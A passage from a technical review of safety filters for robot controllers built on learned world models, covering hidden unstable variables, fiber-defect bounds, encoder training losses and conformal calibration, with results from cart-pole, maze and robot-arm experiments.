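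A runtime monitor also cannot distinguish the safe run from the unsafe one, even if it stores the whole history of latent states and inputs, because that history is identical in both runs. It must therefore either raise an alarm in the safe run or stay silent in the unsafe one. Comparing each predicted latent state with the next observed one does not help, because the latent model $\dot z=u$ is exact and the prediction error is always zero. A filter could use the function $1-z$, which satisfies the barrier inequality on the latent model for every $\alpha$, but its value stays at 1 while the real system fails.

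A different controller could keep this system safe, because only large positive values of $x_2$ are dangerous. With $b=1$, moving $x_1$ quickly to −1 and holding it there makes $x_2$ fall from either starting value, and $h$ then keeps rising. This wouldn't work if large negative values of $x_2$ were dangerous too. Two runs with the same latent history receive the same input, so the gap between their hidden variables grows as $e^t$ whatever the controller does, and at least one of them must eventually become very large in magnitude.

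Variables can also diverge when the state is fully known. Choi, Tomlin and colleagues (2025), in *When are safety filters safe?*, show that a barrier-function filter can enforce its own constraint while its corrections drive the remaining variables to infinity. An engineer can check for this divergence in advance and measure those variables during operation. In the example of Mootz and colleagues, a variable diverges without any input, and neither the filter nor a monitor of the latent state can measure it.

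### Why the variable must be hidden, unstable and unboundedly dangerous

The proof requires all three of these properties of $x_2$: it does not affect the latent state, it grows, and safety falls without limit as it grows.

Suppose $x_2$ affects $x_1$ slightly, so that $c\ne0$. A monitor can then calculate $x_2$ from the motion of the latent state, as $x_2=(\dot z-u)/c$. But this also divides any measurement error by $c$. If $c=0.01$, an error of 0.01 in $\dot z$ becomes an error of 1 in $x_2$. Mootz and colleagues leave open how quickly and accurately a monitor could recover a variable that affects the latent state only slightly.

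If instead $x_2$ decays ($a>0$) and $x_1$ stays within limits, then $x_2$ stays within limits too. A certificate can then use the worst-case value of $x_2$ within its limits.

Finally, suppose that $x_2$ is hidden and grows, but its harmful effect levels off. We can model this by replacing $\ell x_2$ with $\ell\tanh(x_2)$, because $\tanh$ never exceeds 1. The function $\phi(z)=1-z-\ell$ is then a valid certificate. With $\ell=0.5$, keeping $x_1$ at or below 0.5 guarantees safety even as $x_2$ goes to infinity. However, the filter must refuse states with $x_1$ between 0.5 and 1, many of which are safe.

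The braking car with only its distance kept also has a certificate, because its hidden speed is limited.

### The fiber defect and the transfer bound

To measure the loss on a fiber, Mootz and colleagues choose a reference state $x_z$ on it and calculate how far safety can fall below the value at that state. If $R$ is the set of reachable states, the fiber defect is

$$D(z)=\sup_{x\in E^{-1}(z)\cap R}\big[h(x_z)-h(x)\big].$$

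States safer than the reference don't affect a fiber's defect, which is zero if all reachable states on the fiber are equally safe.

The resulting guarantee has two margins, one for model error and one for the fiber defect. The margin for model error is the $L\gamma/\alpha$ of Lutkus and colleagues. The latent barrier function $\phi$ must satisfy the conditions of their argument, which keeps $\phi$ at or above $-L\gamma/\alpha$ on the real system. It must also be calibrated, meaning that $\phi(z)\le h(x_z)$ on every reachable fiber. If $\bar D$ is the largest fiber defect, and it is finite, then

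$$h(x(t))\ \ge\ \phi(z(t))-D(z(t))\ \ge\ -\left(\frac{L\gamma}{\alpha}+\bar D\right).$$

The proof takes three steps. By the definition of the defect, $h(x)\ge h(x_z)-D(z)$. Calibration gives $h(x_z)\ge\phi(z)$, and the model-error argument gives $\phi(z)\ge-L\gamma/\alpha$.

The final lower bound is negative, so it limits how unsafe the system can become but doesn't guarantee safety. To guarantee $h\ge0$, the filter has to enforce a stricter barrier. With a model-error margin of 0.125 and a largest defect of 0.4, it would enforce $\phi-0.525\ge0$. Model error could then push $\phi$ down to 0.4 at worst, which is just enough to cover the defect. The designer has to check the barrier inequality again for the stricter barrier, because the controller may not be able to satisfy it.

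Mootz and colleagues illustrate the bound with the two-variable system, again with $c=0$, $b=1$, $\ell=0.5$ and no input. This time $x_1$ stays at 0.5, and $x_2$ starts anywhere between −0.5 and 0.8. The latent barrier $\phi=1-z$ stays at 0.5. With a decay rate of $a=0.8$, $x_2$ moves towards $0.5/0.8=0.625$, so it never exceeds its largest starting value, 0.8. With $x_2=0$ as the reference, the defect is $0.5\cdot0.8=0.4$. The guaranteed floor for $h$ is therefore $0.5-0.4=0.1$, so the system is safe. The floor is exact because a run that starts at $x_2=0.8$ has $h=0.1$ at the start.

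For slower decay, the same formulas give the following results.

| Decay rate $a$ | Upper limit of $x_2$ | Barrier value | Fiber defect | Guaranteed floor for $h$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | −2 |
| 0 or negative | none | 0.5 | infinite | none |

The barrier value is the same in every row, so it contains no information about how dangerous the system is.

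The general condition for a finite defect is that the hidden variables contract. This means that two states on the same fiber move towards each other at some minimum rate $a$. If the hidden variables start within a distance $V_0$ of zero, and the rest of the system pushes them away from zero at a speed of at most $\kappa$, they can never get farther away than $V_0+\kappa/a$. Beyond a distance of $\kappa/a$, their decay is faster than the push. Two states on a fiber are therefore at most twice that distance apart. If $h$ changes by at most $L_V$ per unit of distance along the fiber,

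$$\bar D\ \le\ 2L_V\left(V_0+\frac{\kappa}{a}\right).$$

This formula can greatly overestimate the defect. For the first row of the table, it gives $2\cdot0.5\cdot(0.8+0.625)=1.425$, although the true defect is 0.4. A designer using it would get a floor of −0.925 and could not show that the system is safe. Contraction guarantees that some finite margin is enough, but that margin may be larger than the whole safe range.

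### A test for linear systems

For a linear system $\dot x=Ax+Bu$ with a linear encoder $z=Cx$, there is a test that someone can run before training a controller or a barrier function. Consider two states that produce the same latent history. They receive the same inputs, so the effect of the inputs cancels out, and their difference $d$ follows $\dot d=Ad$. The differences that stay hidden forever form the unobservable subspace

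$$N=\bigcap_{k\ge0}\ker(CA^k).$$

Let $N_u$ be the part of $N$ in which differences grow, and let $h(x)=w\cdot x+\text{constant}$. The safety function is safety-detectable if

$$w\cdot v=0\quad\text{for every } v\in N_u.$$

The test requires that safety not depend on any direction that is both permanently hidden and growing. In the two-variable system with $c=0$ and $a<0$, the hidden growing direction is $(0,1)$ and $w=(-1,-\ell)$. Their product is $-\ell$, so the test fails unless $\ell=0$. If $\ell=0$, safety doesn't depend on $x_2$, so its growth doesn't matter.

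Mootz and colleagues prove that if the test succeeds, every calibrated latent barrier that meets the model-error conditions has a finite margin, and that if it fails, no continuous certificate exists. The result assumes that the system starts in a bounded set and that the controller keeps the observable part of the state within limits. It also excludes hidden variables on the border between growth and decay, such as the position of an object coasting at constant speed. The claim about a failed test needs one more condition, which excludes controllers that make every run safer and safer, like the one that rescued the first example.

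Passing the test can guarantee less than it appears to. If $c$ is 0.001 instead of zero, $x_2$ is no longer permanently hidden, and the system passes. But $x_2$ now belongs to the observable part of the state, so the theorem applies only if the controller already keeps it within limits. That may be very difficult when the controller has to infer $x_2$ from such a weak signal.

Toso, Ye and Anderson (2025), in *Learning Stabilizing Policies via an Unstable Subspace Representation*, point out that large unstable systems often have only a few unstable modes (independent patterns of motion that grow without correction), and that stabilising those modes stabilises the whole system. For a safety certificate to exist, the encoder needs to keep only the growing modes that affect safety, which may be few. A small margin may require it to keep more, because decaying modes also contribute to the fiber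 defect.

### Two carts with identical latent histories

A pole balanced on a cart is a physical example of the failure. Mootz and colleagues simulated a cart on a track that extends 2 m either side of the centre, with $h=1-|p|/2$, where $p$ is the cart's position. The encoder keeps only the pole's angle and rotation rate. Without friction, the pole's motion depends on these two numbers and the force on the cart, but not on the cart's position or speed, so the latent model can be exact.

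They started two runs with the pole tilted by 0.1 radians. In one, the cart was at rest in the centre. In the other, it was 1.5 m from the centre and moving outwards at 0.5 m/s. The latent histories were identical, and the controller balanced the pole both times. The first cart ran off one end of the track after 9.0 seconds, and the second ran off the other end after 1.8 seconds.

No other controller with the same latent input could have kept both carts on the track. Equal forces change both speeds equally, so the second cart keeps moving at 0.5 m/s relative to the first. The distance between them is $1.5+0.5t$ metres, which reaches the track's full 4 m length after five seconds. After that, at least one cart must be off the track.

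The linear test excludes the border between growth and decay, where the cart's position lies, so Mootz and colleagues examined the fiber over zero directly. The cart can roll away under an upright pole without changing the latent state, so this fiber contains states with the cart arbitrarily far from the centre, which rules out a certificate.

### Encoders with and without a readable cart position

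A learned encoder usually mixes its inputs instead of discarding one completely. To study that case, Mootz and colleagues trained 60 small neural networks to compress the cart-pole's four variables to two. Every network learned to predict how this two-variable latent state moves and to imitate an expert controller that used the full state. For 30 of the networks, they added a readout loss, which penalises errors in recovering the cart's position from the latent state with a linear formula.

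On new runs, the readout loss reduced the average error in recovered position from 13.9 cm to 0.6 cm, and encoders trained with and without it imitated the expert equally well. The comparison excludes one encoder trained without the loss because it let the cart leave the track.

They estimated the fiber defect in two ways and kept the larger value. First, they searched the recorded states for pairs with almost the same latent state but very different safety. Second, they started from a recorded state and moved along its fiber in whichever direction made $h$ fall. The median defect was 0.803 for the plain encoders and 0.032 for those with the readout loss, and the two groups did not overlap. These medians correspond to 1.6 m and 6 cm in cart position.

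The estimated model error did not separate the plain encoders from the others. It ranged from 0.23 to 2.27 for the plain encoders, with an average of 0.96, and from 0.38 to 3.49 for the others, with an average of 1.29. A designer who chose encoders by their model error would, if anything, have preferred the plain encoders, which were the wrong group.

Mootz and colleagues call the estimated bound usable if the sum of the two margins is smaller than the highest value of the calibrated barrier, so that some states remain acceptable. With $\alpha=4$, the bound was usable for 29 of the 30 encoders with the readout loss and for none of the 29 plain ones. The plain encoders' model-error margin averaged 0.195. Adding the median defect of 0.803 gives almost exactly 1, the maximum of $h$, which leaves almost no room for acceptable states.

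For the encoders with the readout loss, model error accounted for most of the remaining margin. Their average model-error margin was 0.345, about ten times the median defect. This margin is inversely proportional to $\alpha$, so the number of usable encoders rose from 3 at $\alpha=1$ to 30 at $\alpha=8$. No plain encoder was usable at any of the four values of $\alpha$ tested.

The controllers for 59 of the 60 encoders kept the cart on the track in every test run, so most of the plain encoders behaved safely even though the bound was unusable for them. With the remaining encoder, the cart reached the end of the track in one run while the latent barrier, calibrated on the other runs, still had a value of 0.26.

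Mootz and colleagues stress that their estimates certify nothing, because sampling can miss the worst state on a fiber. The system is also small, and unlike an image-based world model, the encoders had the advantage of receiving the true state as input and learning from true states, their rates of change and a full-state expert. None of the examples includes a safety filter, and the theory covers only encoders without memory. The defect also requires a numerical safety function. Mootz and colleagues explain in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* that if the only data are labels of safe and unsafe, a single mixed fiber gives the highest possible defect of 1, so the number can't rank encoders.

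### Why accurate prediction can discard unstable modes

The readout loss worked because someone knew that the cart's position mattered for safety. Many world models instead learn mainly by predicting their own next latent state. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), for example, learns this way without having to reconstruct images. An encoder could make the prediction perfect by giving the same output for every input, so designers add a second term to the training loss. One such term, SIGReg, pushes the latent states to spread out like a standard normal distribution.

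These two terms don't guarantee that the encoder keeps the unstable modes, as Toso, LeCun and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models*, prove with a simple construction. For a linear system in discrete time, one can separate the state into an unstable part $x_u$ and a stable part $x_s$, so that

$$x_u'=A_ux_u+\Delta x_s+B_ua,\qquad x_s'=A_sx_s+B_sa,$$

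where $a$ is now the action and a prime marks the next step. The stable part evolves without any influence from the unstable part. An encoder that keeps only $x_s$ can therefore predict its next latent state exactly. If $x_s$ is normally distributed in the data, rescaling it also minimises the SIGReg term. The training loss is then as low as it can be, and the latent state contains nothing about $x_u$.

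The two-variable example uses the equations $x_u'=1.25x_u+a$ and $x_s'=0.85x_s+0.6a$. Without correction, a deviation of 0.01 in $x_u$ grows to 0.87 in 20 steps, while a model that keeps only $x_s$ predicts $x_s$ perfectly at every step. An encoder that kept only $x_u$ would predict $x_u$ equally well, so minimizing prediction loss does not favor keeping $x_u$.

Recorded data can make the problem worse. A controller that avoids failures spends most of its time near balance, so the recordings contain very little variation in the unstable direction. Toso and colleagues simulated this in the example by varying the starting values 30 times as much along the stable direction as along the unstable one. The encoder they trained with SIGReg learned the wrong direction, and the controller based on it failed to stabilise the system.

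They also prove that a controller using only latent states, even with memory, can stabilise a linear system if and only if every mode that doesn't decay remains observable through the encoder. This assumes that a controller with the full state could stabilise the system. The condition is stricter than safety-detectability, which allows an unstable mode to stay hidden if it has no effect on safety.

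### Recovering actions from latent states

To counter this, Toso and colleagues add a network that reconstructs all $H$ of the robot's actions in a short recording from the first and last latent states, $z_0$ and $z_H$. The endpoint inverse-dynamics loss is the average squared error of the reconstructed actions. Random actions move the unstable modes too, so an encoder that discards those modes may also discard information about the actions.

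For a linear system, write $F$ for the matrix that maps states to latent states, and $\mathbf a$ for the list of actions. Leaving out constant terms, the final latent state is

$$z_H=FA^Hx_0+F\,\mathcal C_H\,\mathbf a,\qquad \mathcal C_H=\big[A^{H-1}B,\ \dots,\ AB,\ B\big].$$

Suppose the recordings contain sufficiently varied actions and a linear network recovers all of them exactly. Then different action sequences from the same start must produce different values of $z_H$, so the encoder can't discard any direction in which $H$ actions can move the state, including unstable ones.

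Longer recordings should favour the unstable modes, because the effect of an action on them keeps growing. Over 3 steps in the example, the squared effects of a unit action total 5.0 for the unstable variable and 0.8 for the stable one. Over 10 steps, they total 152 and 1.2. Toso and colleagues prove that, as $H$ grows, the directions in which actions have the most effect converge to the unstable ones.

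But the exact guarantee rarely applies to a compressed state, because exact reconstruction needs at least as many latent numbers as there are action values to recover. If the encoder in the example keeps only $x_s$, a single action can still be recovered as $a=(x_s'-0.85x_s)/0.6$, so requiring the reconstruction of one action doesn't rule out this encoder. Requiring two would, but that takes two latent numbers, as many as the full state has. Likewise, in any linear system with one input that can reach every direction, the theorem guarantees that an unstable mode is kept only if the latent state is at least as large as the full state. Toso and colleagues accept that exact reconstruction is often impossible and use the loss as an incentive, so the support for it is experimental.

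They trained world models for a simulated cart-pole from camera images and direct measurements of all four state variables, so the inputs contained the full state. They then computed a linear feedback controller from each latent model. The controller failed in all ten trials when the model was trained with SIGReg, whether the model had learned to predict one step or several. It succeeded in all ten when the model was trained with one-step prediction and the endpoint loss instead of SIGReg.

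But planners that search over action sequences and replan as they go balanced the pole in at least nine of ten trials even with the SIGReg models, so those models can't have lost the unstable mode completely. They represented it too poorly for linear feedback to work, which is a milder failure than the one in the proof.

A simulated two-legged walker also moved faster when its planner used a latent model trained with the endpoint loss rather than SIGReg. It averaged 2.91 m/s, compared with at most 0.46 m/s with the SIGReg models and 3.61 m/s when the planner used the true simulator. The choice of loss made little difference in a maze task without unstable modes.

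With a frozen iBOT image encoder, linear feedback balanced the pole in all ten trials when the model used both multi-step prediction and the endpoint loss. Every version with a frozen DINOv2 encoder failed. Near balance, small movements of the cart-pole changed DINOv2's output 22 to 26 times as much as the physical state, while for iBOT the ratio was close to 1. This sensitivity makes it hard to learn a latent model in which the balanced pole stays still.

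A training loss based on actions can preserve only information about what the actions affect. In *Sensorimotor World Models*, Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026) trained an encoder to recover single actions from images of two dots, one moved by the actions and the other moving randomly. The encoder kept the position of the dot that the actions moved and discarded the position of the other. They acknowledge that this may remove information other tasks need, but consider it an advantage. It can be a serious problem for a safety filter, because an object that moves independently of the actions may be a pedestrian.

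Latent states can omit even the position of a stationary obstacle. Mootz and colleagues used the endpoint loss to train a world model on a maze in which a ball had to avoid a block that was clearly visible in the images. They then compared 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, which made the same push safe in one scene and unsafe in the other. The latent states in each pair were practically identical, and a filter trained on them did not distinguish the two scenes in any pair.

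## How many safe actions a lossy representation makes a filter refuse

A filter that cannot distinguish the two maze scenes can still prevent most collisions if it refuses enough pushes. Engineers often use conformal calibration to set how much it refuses. This method limits how often a filter accepts an unsafe action, and it works with any encoder, including one that has discarded information about the hazard. With a poor encoder, however, the filter must refuse more safe actions to stay within that limit.

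### What conformal calibration promises

Suppose a filter gives every proposed action a danger score and refuses those that score at or above a threshold $\tau$. To choose $\tau$, an engineer takes $n$ unsafe actions not used in training and sorts their scores. If the filter is allowed to accept up to a share $\delta$ of unsafe actions, $\tau$ is the $k$-th smallest score, where $k$ is $\delta(n+1)$ rounded down.

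Suppose nine unsafe actions score 0.15, 0.35, 0.50, 0.60, 0.70, 0.80, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95. With $\delta=20\%$, $k$ is 2 and $\tau$ is 0.35, the second-lowest score, so the filter accepts only actions that score below 0.35.

Before anyone sees the scores, a tenth unsafe action from the same source is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all ten. The filter accepts it only if it ranks lowest or second lowest, which has a probability of 2/10, or 20%. This calculation uses only the ranking, so it holds for a bad score as well as a good one. But the ten actions have to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely, as it is for independent draws from the same set of situations.

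The method needs at least $1/\delta-1$ unsafe examples, which is 49 for a 2% target and 499 for 0.2%. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024) add in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* that the method is not much stricter than necessary, since the average rate is within $1/(n+1)$ of the target if no two scores are equal.

The 20% is an average over possible calibration sets and over all kinds of unsafe action. With only nine calibration examples, there is a 7% chance of a threshold that accepts more than 40% of future unsafe actions. A larger calibration set makes this much less likely, but it doesn't stop the error rate from differing between kinds of action. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose forecasts are right for 95% of patients but could be wrong for every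 patient under 25. Similarly, if one kind of hazard makes up a tenth of all hazards, a filter that misses 2% overall could miss 20% of that kind and none of the others.

Barber and colleagues cite proofs that, without assumptions about the data, no method can guarantee an error rate for each individual case unless its predictions are too vague to be useful. For a filter, the equivalent of a vague prediction is refusing almost everything. Protecting every group above a certain size is nearly as hard. Calibrating the whole filter to miss at most 0.2% of hazards keeps misses at or below 2% in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the hazards. Barber and colleagues prove for prediction intervals that no method does much better than this.

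Kim and colleagues calibrated their rice-pouring filters this way, and they did not learn that the camera-only filter refused most harmless pours until they ran the robot.

### Counting the overlap

In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz and colleagues use recorded data to estimate how many safe actions a lossy representation makes a filter refuse. Each recorded transition consists of a latent state, an action and a label. The label is "safe" if a fixed backup policy, such as braking, can still prevent a failure after the action, and "hazard" otherwise. These labels are too coarse to rank encoders by their fiber defect.

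Latent states and actions are continuous, so practically no two recorded transitions have exactly the same values, and one cannot simply count mixed fibers either. Mootz and colleagues therefore group similar latent states and similar actions into cells. The overlap is the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains a hazard. The example below has 100 safe transitions and 20 hazards.

| Cell | Safe transitions | Hazards |
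|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 1 |
| C | 15 | 4 |
| D | 5 | 15 |

Cells B, C and D contain hazards, and together they hold 50 of the 100 safe transitions, so the overlap is 50%.

In general, if cell $j$ contains $a_j$ safe transitions and $b_j$ hazards, the overlap is

$$D_0=\frac{\sum_{j:\,b_j\ge1}a_j}{\sum_j a_j}.$$

A filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse every cell with $b_j\ge1$ to avoid accepting any recorded hazard. It then also refuses the safe transitions in those cells, which make up a share $D_0$ of all safe transitions. It doesn't need to refuse any other cells, so $D_0$ is the minimum share of safe transitions it must refuse. For the braking car with only its distance kept, the corresponding share was 40%.

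The minimum depends heavily on rare events. In the example, cell B has one hazard, and accepting that cell would reduce refusals from 50% to 20%. The minimum also depends on cell size. Splitting cell B into two halves with 15 safe transitions each leaves the hazard in only one half and reduces the overlap to 35%. The overlap can range from zero, with a separate cell for each transition, to 100%, with a single cell for everything. It therefore means little on its own, but it can be used to compare encoders on the same data at the same resolution.

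### Three filters for one planner

Mootz and colleagues made this comparison in a simulated U-shaped maze, where a planner pushes a ball towards a goal. In each episode, a block occupies one of seven places. The encoders receive the ball's position and velocity and two camera images, and only the images contain information about the block. An action consists of five pushes, and the backup policy brakes the ball. An action is a hazard if the ball touches a wall or the block, either during the pushes or while braking. In 3,000 recorded episodes of random actions, about 17% of the transitions were hazards.

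The three filters differ in where the safety labels enter the training:

- **Classifier on the planner's latent state.** The world model learns without safety labels. A classifier then learns to recognise hazards from its latent state, which has 192 numbers.
- **Joint training.** The world model has the same design, but it also learns to predict the safety label. The planner's world model stays unchanged, and only the filter uses the new latent state.
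- **Separate safety encoder.** A second, smaller encoder learns from the safety labels alone and outputs 20 numbers. The planner continues to use the original world model.

To measure the overlap, Mootz and colleagues divided each latent space into 100 cells and the actions into nine groups. They then trained the same kind of small classifier on each latent state and calibrated it to miss at most 2% of hazards.

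| | Planner's latent state | Joint training | Separate encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 0.96–0.97 | 0.94–0.96 | 0.44–0.46 |
| Safe actions refused | 30% | 32% | 16% |
| All hazards accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Block hazards accepted | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |

All three filters came close to the 2% target, but the one with the separate encoder refused about half as many safe actions as the others. Adding the labels to the world model's training helped very little. Mootz and colleagues tried only one training run with one weight on the safety labels, so a heavier weight might work better.

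The trained filters refused far fewer safe actions than expected from the overlap alone. A classifier takes the latent state itself as input, so its output can vary within a cell, and the calibration also allows it to miss a few hazards. The overlap is a strict minimum only for filters that make one decision per cell.

### A hazard hidden by the average

The filter on the planner's latent state accepted 1.8% of all hazards, as intended, but 15.3% of those that the block caused, so the block caused at most roughly 12% of the hazards. The walls caused the rest, and since they never move, the ball's position and velocity are enough to predict a collision with them. Because the filter performed well on wall hazards, an engineer who checked only the overall rate would conclude that it worked as specified and miss its poor performance on the block.

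This filter refused the push in both scenes of 484 of the 600 scene pairs and accepted it in both scenes of the other 116. With the separate encoder, the filter refused the hazardous push and accepted the safe one in 86% of pairs.

A stricter target would reduce the number of missed block hazards, but the filter would refuse many safe actions. At a target of 0.2%, the filter on the planner's latent state refused 67% of safe actions, compared with 28% for the filter on the separate encoder. If the recordings identify which hazards the block caused, an engineer could calibrate on those alone to control their average miss rate. The filter would still have to treat both scenes of a pair alike, and someone would have to suspect in advance that the encoder had lost information about the block.

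### What the refusals did to the planner

Mootz and colleagues then ran the planner with each filter in 150 new episodes. In the table, "stopped short" means the ball neither reached the goal nor touched anything within 60 actions. The counts of goals reached and of episodes stopped short include only the 109 episodes in which the block did not cut off the goal.

| Filter | Goals reached | Stopped short | Wall contacts | Block contacts |
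|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 0% | 37% | 11% |
| Planner's latent state | 39% | 61% | 1% | 3% |
| Joint training | 32% | 68% | 0% | 1% |
| Separate encoder | 72% | 22% | 6% | 1% |
| Full state, for reference | 74% | 22% | 3% | 0% |

A refusal rate of 30% stopped the ball short in 61% of episodes. After each refusal, the ball brakes and the planner tries again, often from nearly the same place, so the filter may keep refusing its actions.

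The separate encoder let the planner reach as many goals as it did without a filter, but 6% of episodes ended in contact with a wall. About 7% ended in a collision with either a wall or the block, compared with 4% for the planner's latent state and 1% for joint training. The other two filters may have had fewer collisions partly because they so often kept the ball from moving. That can't be the whole explanation, because the filter with the full state reached slightly more goals than the separate encoder, with half as many wall contacts.

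### How far the comparison carries

The separate encoder had the lowest overlap at all three cell sizes that Mootz and colleagues tried.

| Latent cells | Planner's latent state | Joint training | Separate encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.97–1.00 | 1.00 | 0.52–0.54 |
| 100 | 0.96–0.97 | 0.94–0.96 | 0.44–0.46 |
| 200 | 0.84–0.86 | 0.78–0.81 | 0.37 |

The ranking of the other two depends on the number of cells. With 200 cells, joint training had slightly lower overlap than the planner's latent state, but its filter refused slightly more safe actions. Small differences in overlap therefore don't reliably predict which filter will refuse fewer safe actions.

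The refusal rate also depends on how easily a small classifier can use the information it receives. Given only the ball's position and velocity, the same kind of classifier refused 56% of safe actions. With the planner's latent state, which added almost no information about the block, it refused 30%, probably because the ball's relation to the walls was encoded in a form that was easier to use. Even with the full state, the classifier refused 26%, compared with 16% with the separate encoder. Some of the separate encoder's advantage may therefore come from making information easier to use, but the scene pairs show that it also kept information that the planner's latent state had lost.

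These results come from one maze and one world model. The calibration also used random actions, while a planner chooses its actions deliberately and may run into different hazards. Each refusal by the filter also changes where the ball goes next, and so which situations it encounters. Mootz and colleagues leave extending the bound to a planner's actions to future work.

Even where the bound applies, it covers only one action at a time. Suppose that 17% of proposals are hazards, as in the recordings, and that the filter accepts each one independently with probability 2%. About 18% of 60-action episodes would then include at least one accepted hazard.

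### Verifying a substitute for an image-based controller

Conformal calibration can also be combined with exact verification. Geng, Baldauf and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging Dimensions*, wanted to verify controllers that steer using camera images, which have far too many inputs for exact methods. They did this in four steps:

1. They ran the image-based controller in a setting where the true physical state was known, and trained small networks to imitate it using only that state.
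2. For each small network, a verification tool computed a tube that contains every trajectory the network can produce from a given set of starting states.
3. They ran both controllers from the same 60 random starting states in each region and recorded the largest gap between each pair of trajectories. For a 95% target, conformal calibration takes the third-largest of the 60 gaps as the error bound.
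4. They widened the tube by this bound. If the widened tube ended inside the goal region, they counted the starting states as verified.

In another version, they bounded the difference between the two controllers' actions and allowed for it at every step. The table gives the share of truly safe starting areas that each method verified, using several small networks per system. For comparison, a purely statistical method applied conformal calibration directly to the image-based controller.

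| System | Statistics only | Trajectory bound | Action bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 66% | 79% | 41% |
| Mountain car | 47% | 72% | 27% |
| Cart-pole | 67% | 75% | 72% |

Even the best method left 21 to 28% of the safe areas unverified. More than 97% of the areas it verified were safe in simulation. When Geng and colleagues added noise to the link between states and images, the share of safe areas verified for the pendulum fell from 79% to 53%, but the verdicts remained correct.

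Their theorem is stronger than this evidence supports. Under the theorem, the widened tube contains all trajectories of the image-based controller with a probability of at least 95%, but the calibration supports that probability only for a single random starting state. Suppose the two controllers behave very differently from 3% of starting states. A sample of 60 contains fewer than three such states about 73% of the time, and the third-largest gap then doesn't reflect them. The tube would miss those trajectories far more than 5% of the time. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that sampling from a fixed distribution weakens the exhaustive guarantee of formal verification.

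### Planning with calibrated prediction errors

In *Pixels to Proofs*, Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) calibrate a world model's prediction errors and allow for them when planning. For each step of a plan, they compute a region that should contain the difference between the predicted and actual next latent state. The planner designs a feedback controller along with the plan and calculates how far the errors could push the system off course despite the controller. This gives a tube around the plan in latent space. The planner looks for a plan whose whole tube is safe according to a classifier whose threshold is calibrated on unsafe images.

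Dividing a plan's allowed failure probability among its steps limits the risk for the whole plan. If a ten-step plan has a 10% limit, each step gets 1%, so the probability that at least one step fails is at most 10%, however the errors are related.

Each task was simulated in about 35 trials. In one task, a robot arm had to move a cube without raising its gripper above 9 cm. The full method respected the limit in 94% of trials, while the same planner without tubes did so in at most 31%. In another task, two arms had to move a rope over an obstacle. The full method never touched the obstacle and completed the task in 89% of trials, while the planner without tubes was safe in 69 to 78%. A Hamilton-Jacobi filter on the latent state completed every rope trial but was safe in only 37%.

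These are good results, but they don't establish the guarantee. For the rope, Nath and colleagues set the failure level to 0.4, so even if that level applies to a whole plan, the theorem guarantees only a 60% chance that the latent state stays in the tube. This probability covers one plan, while the robot makes a new plan at every step. It also leaves out the classifier's errors, so the latent state can stay inside the tube while the real system is unsafe. The calibration data came from the same expert runs used to train the models, which could make the errors look smaller than they would be in new situations. All 35 trials were safe, but that is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 8%. Nath and colleagues also ran their planner on a real pair of arms, but without the safety constraints.

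### A threshold that adapts during operation

Successive states of a moving robot are not exchangeable, because each depends on the one before. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) addresses this problem with a method that adjusts how conservative its prediction sets are after every observation. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) applies the method to a learned Hamilton-Jacobi filter.

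Their filter predicts the safety value of each action and updates that value after the next observation. From past overestimates, it calculates an allowance and subtracts it from new predictions. If the result is too low, the backup policy takes over. An error occurs when an overestimate exceeds the allowance. The method then adjusts its working error rate $\alpha_t$ by

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\lambda(\alpha-\mathrm{err}_t),$$

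where $\alpha$ is the target rate and $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 after an error and 0 otherwise. A lower $\alpha_t$ means a larger allowance. With the settings in their car experiment, $\alpha=0.2$ and $\lambda=0.05$, each error lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.04 and each correct step raises it by 0.01. The two balance when one step in five is an error, which is the target.

This holds for any sequence of observations, but only as a long-run average. After $T$ steps, the error rate differs from the target by at most

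$$\frac{\max\{\alpha_1,1-\alpha_1\}+\lambda}{T\lambda}.$$

Starting from $\alpha_1=0.2$, the limit is 17 percentage points after 100 steps and 1.7 after 1,000. The errors can also be concentrated in the steps where the filter accepts the task controller's actions. If it accepts them half the time, up to 40% of the accepted actions could be errors. Huriot and colleagues also state a 20% limit for accepted actions, but this doesn't follow from their theorem.

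An error here is also a disagreement between two outputs of the same learned value function. If the encoder has lost the block, both outputs can fail to reflect it, and nothing then makes the filter more cautious. Huriot and colleagues recognise that a latent state may correspond to several true states, and describe their guarantee as soft.

In a test of the method, a simulated car had to reach a series of goals while avoiding obstacles, using camera images. Over 1,000 steps, the learned safety value was negative in 140 steps with a fixed threshold and in 36 with the adaptive one. These counts don't measure collisions. Without a filter, the car reached 5.9 goals per run on average. With either filter, it reached only about 1.2, and the backup policy was in control more than 40% of the time.
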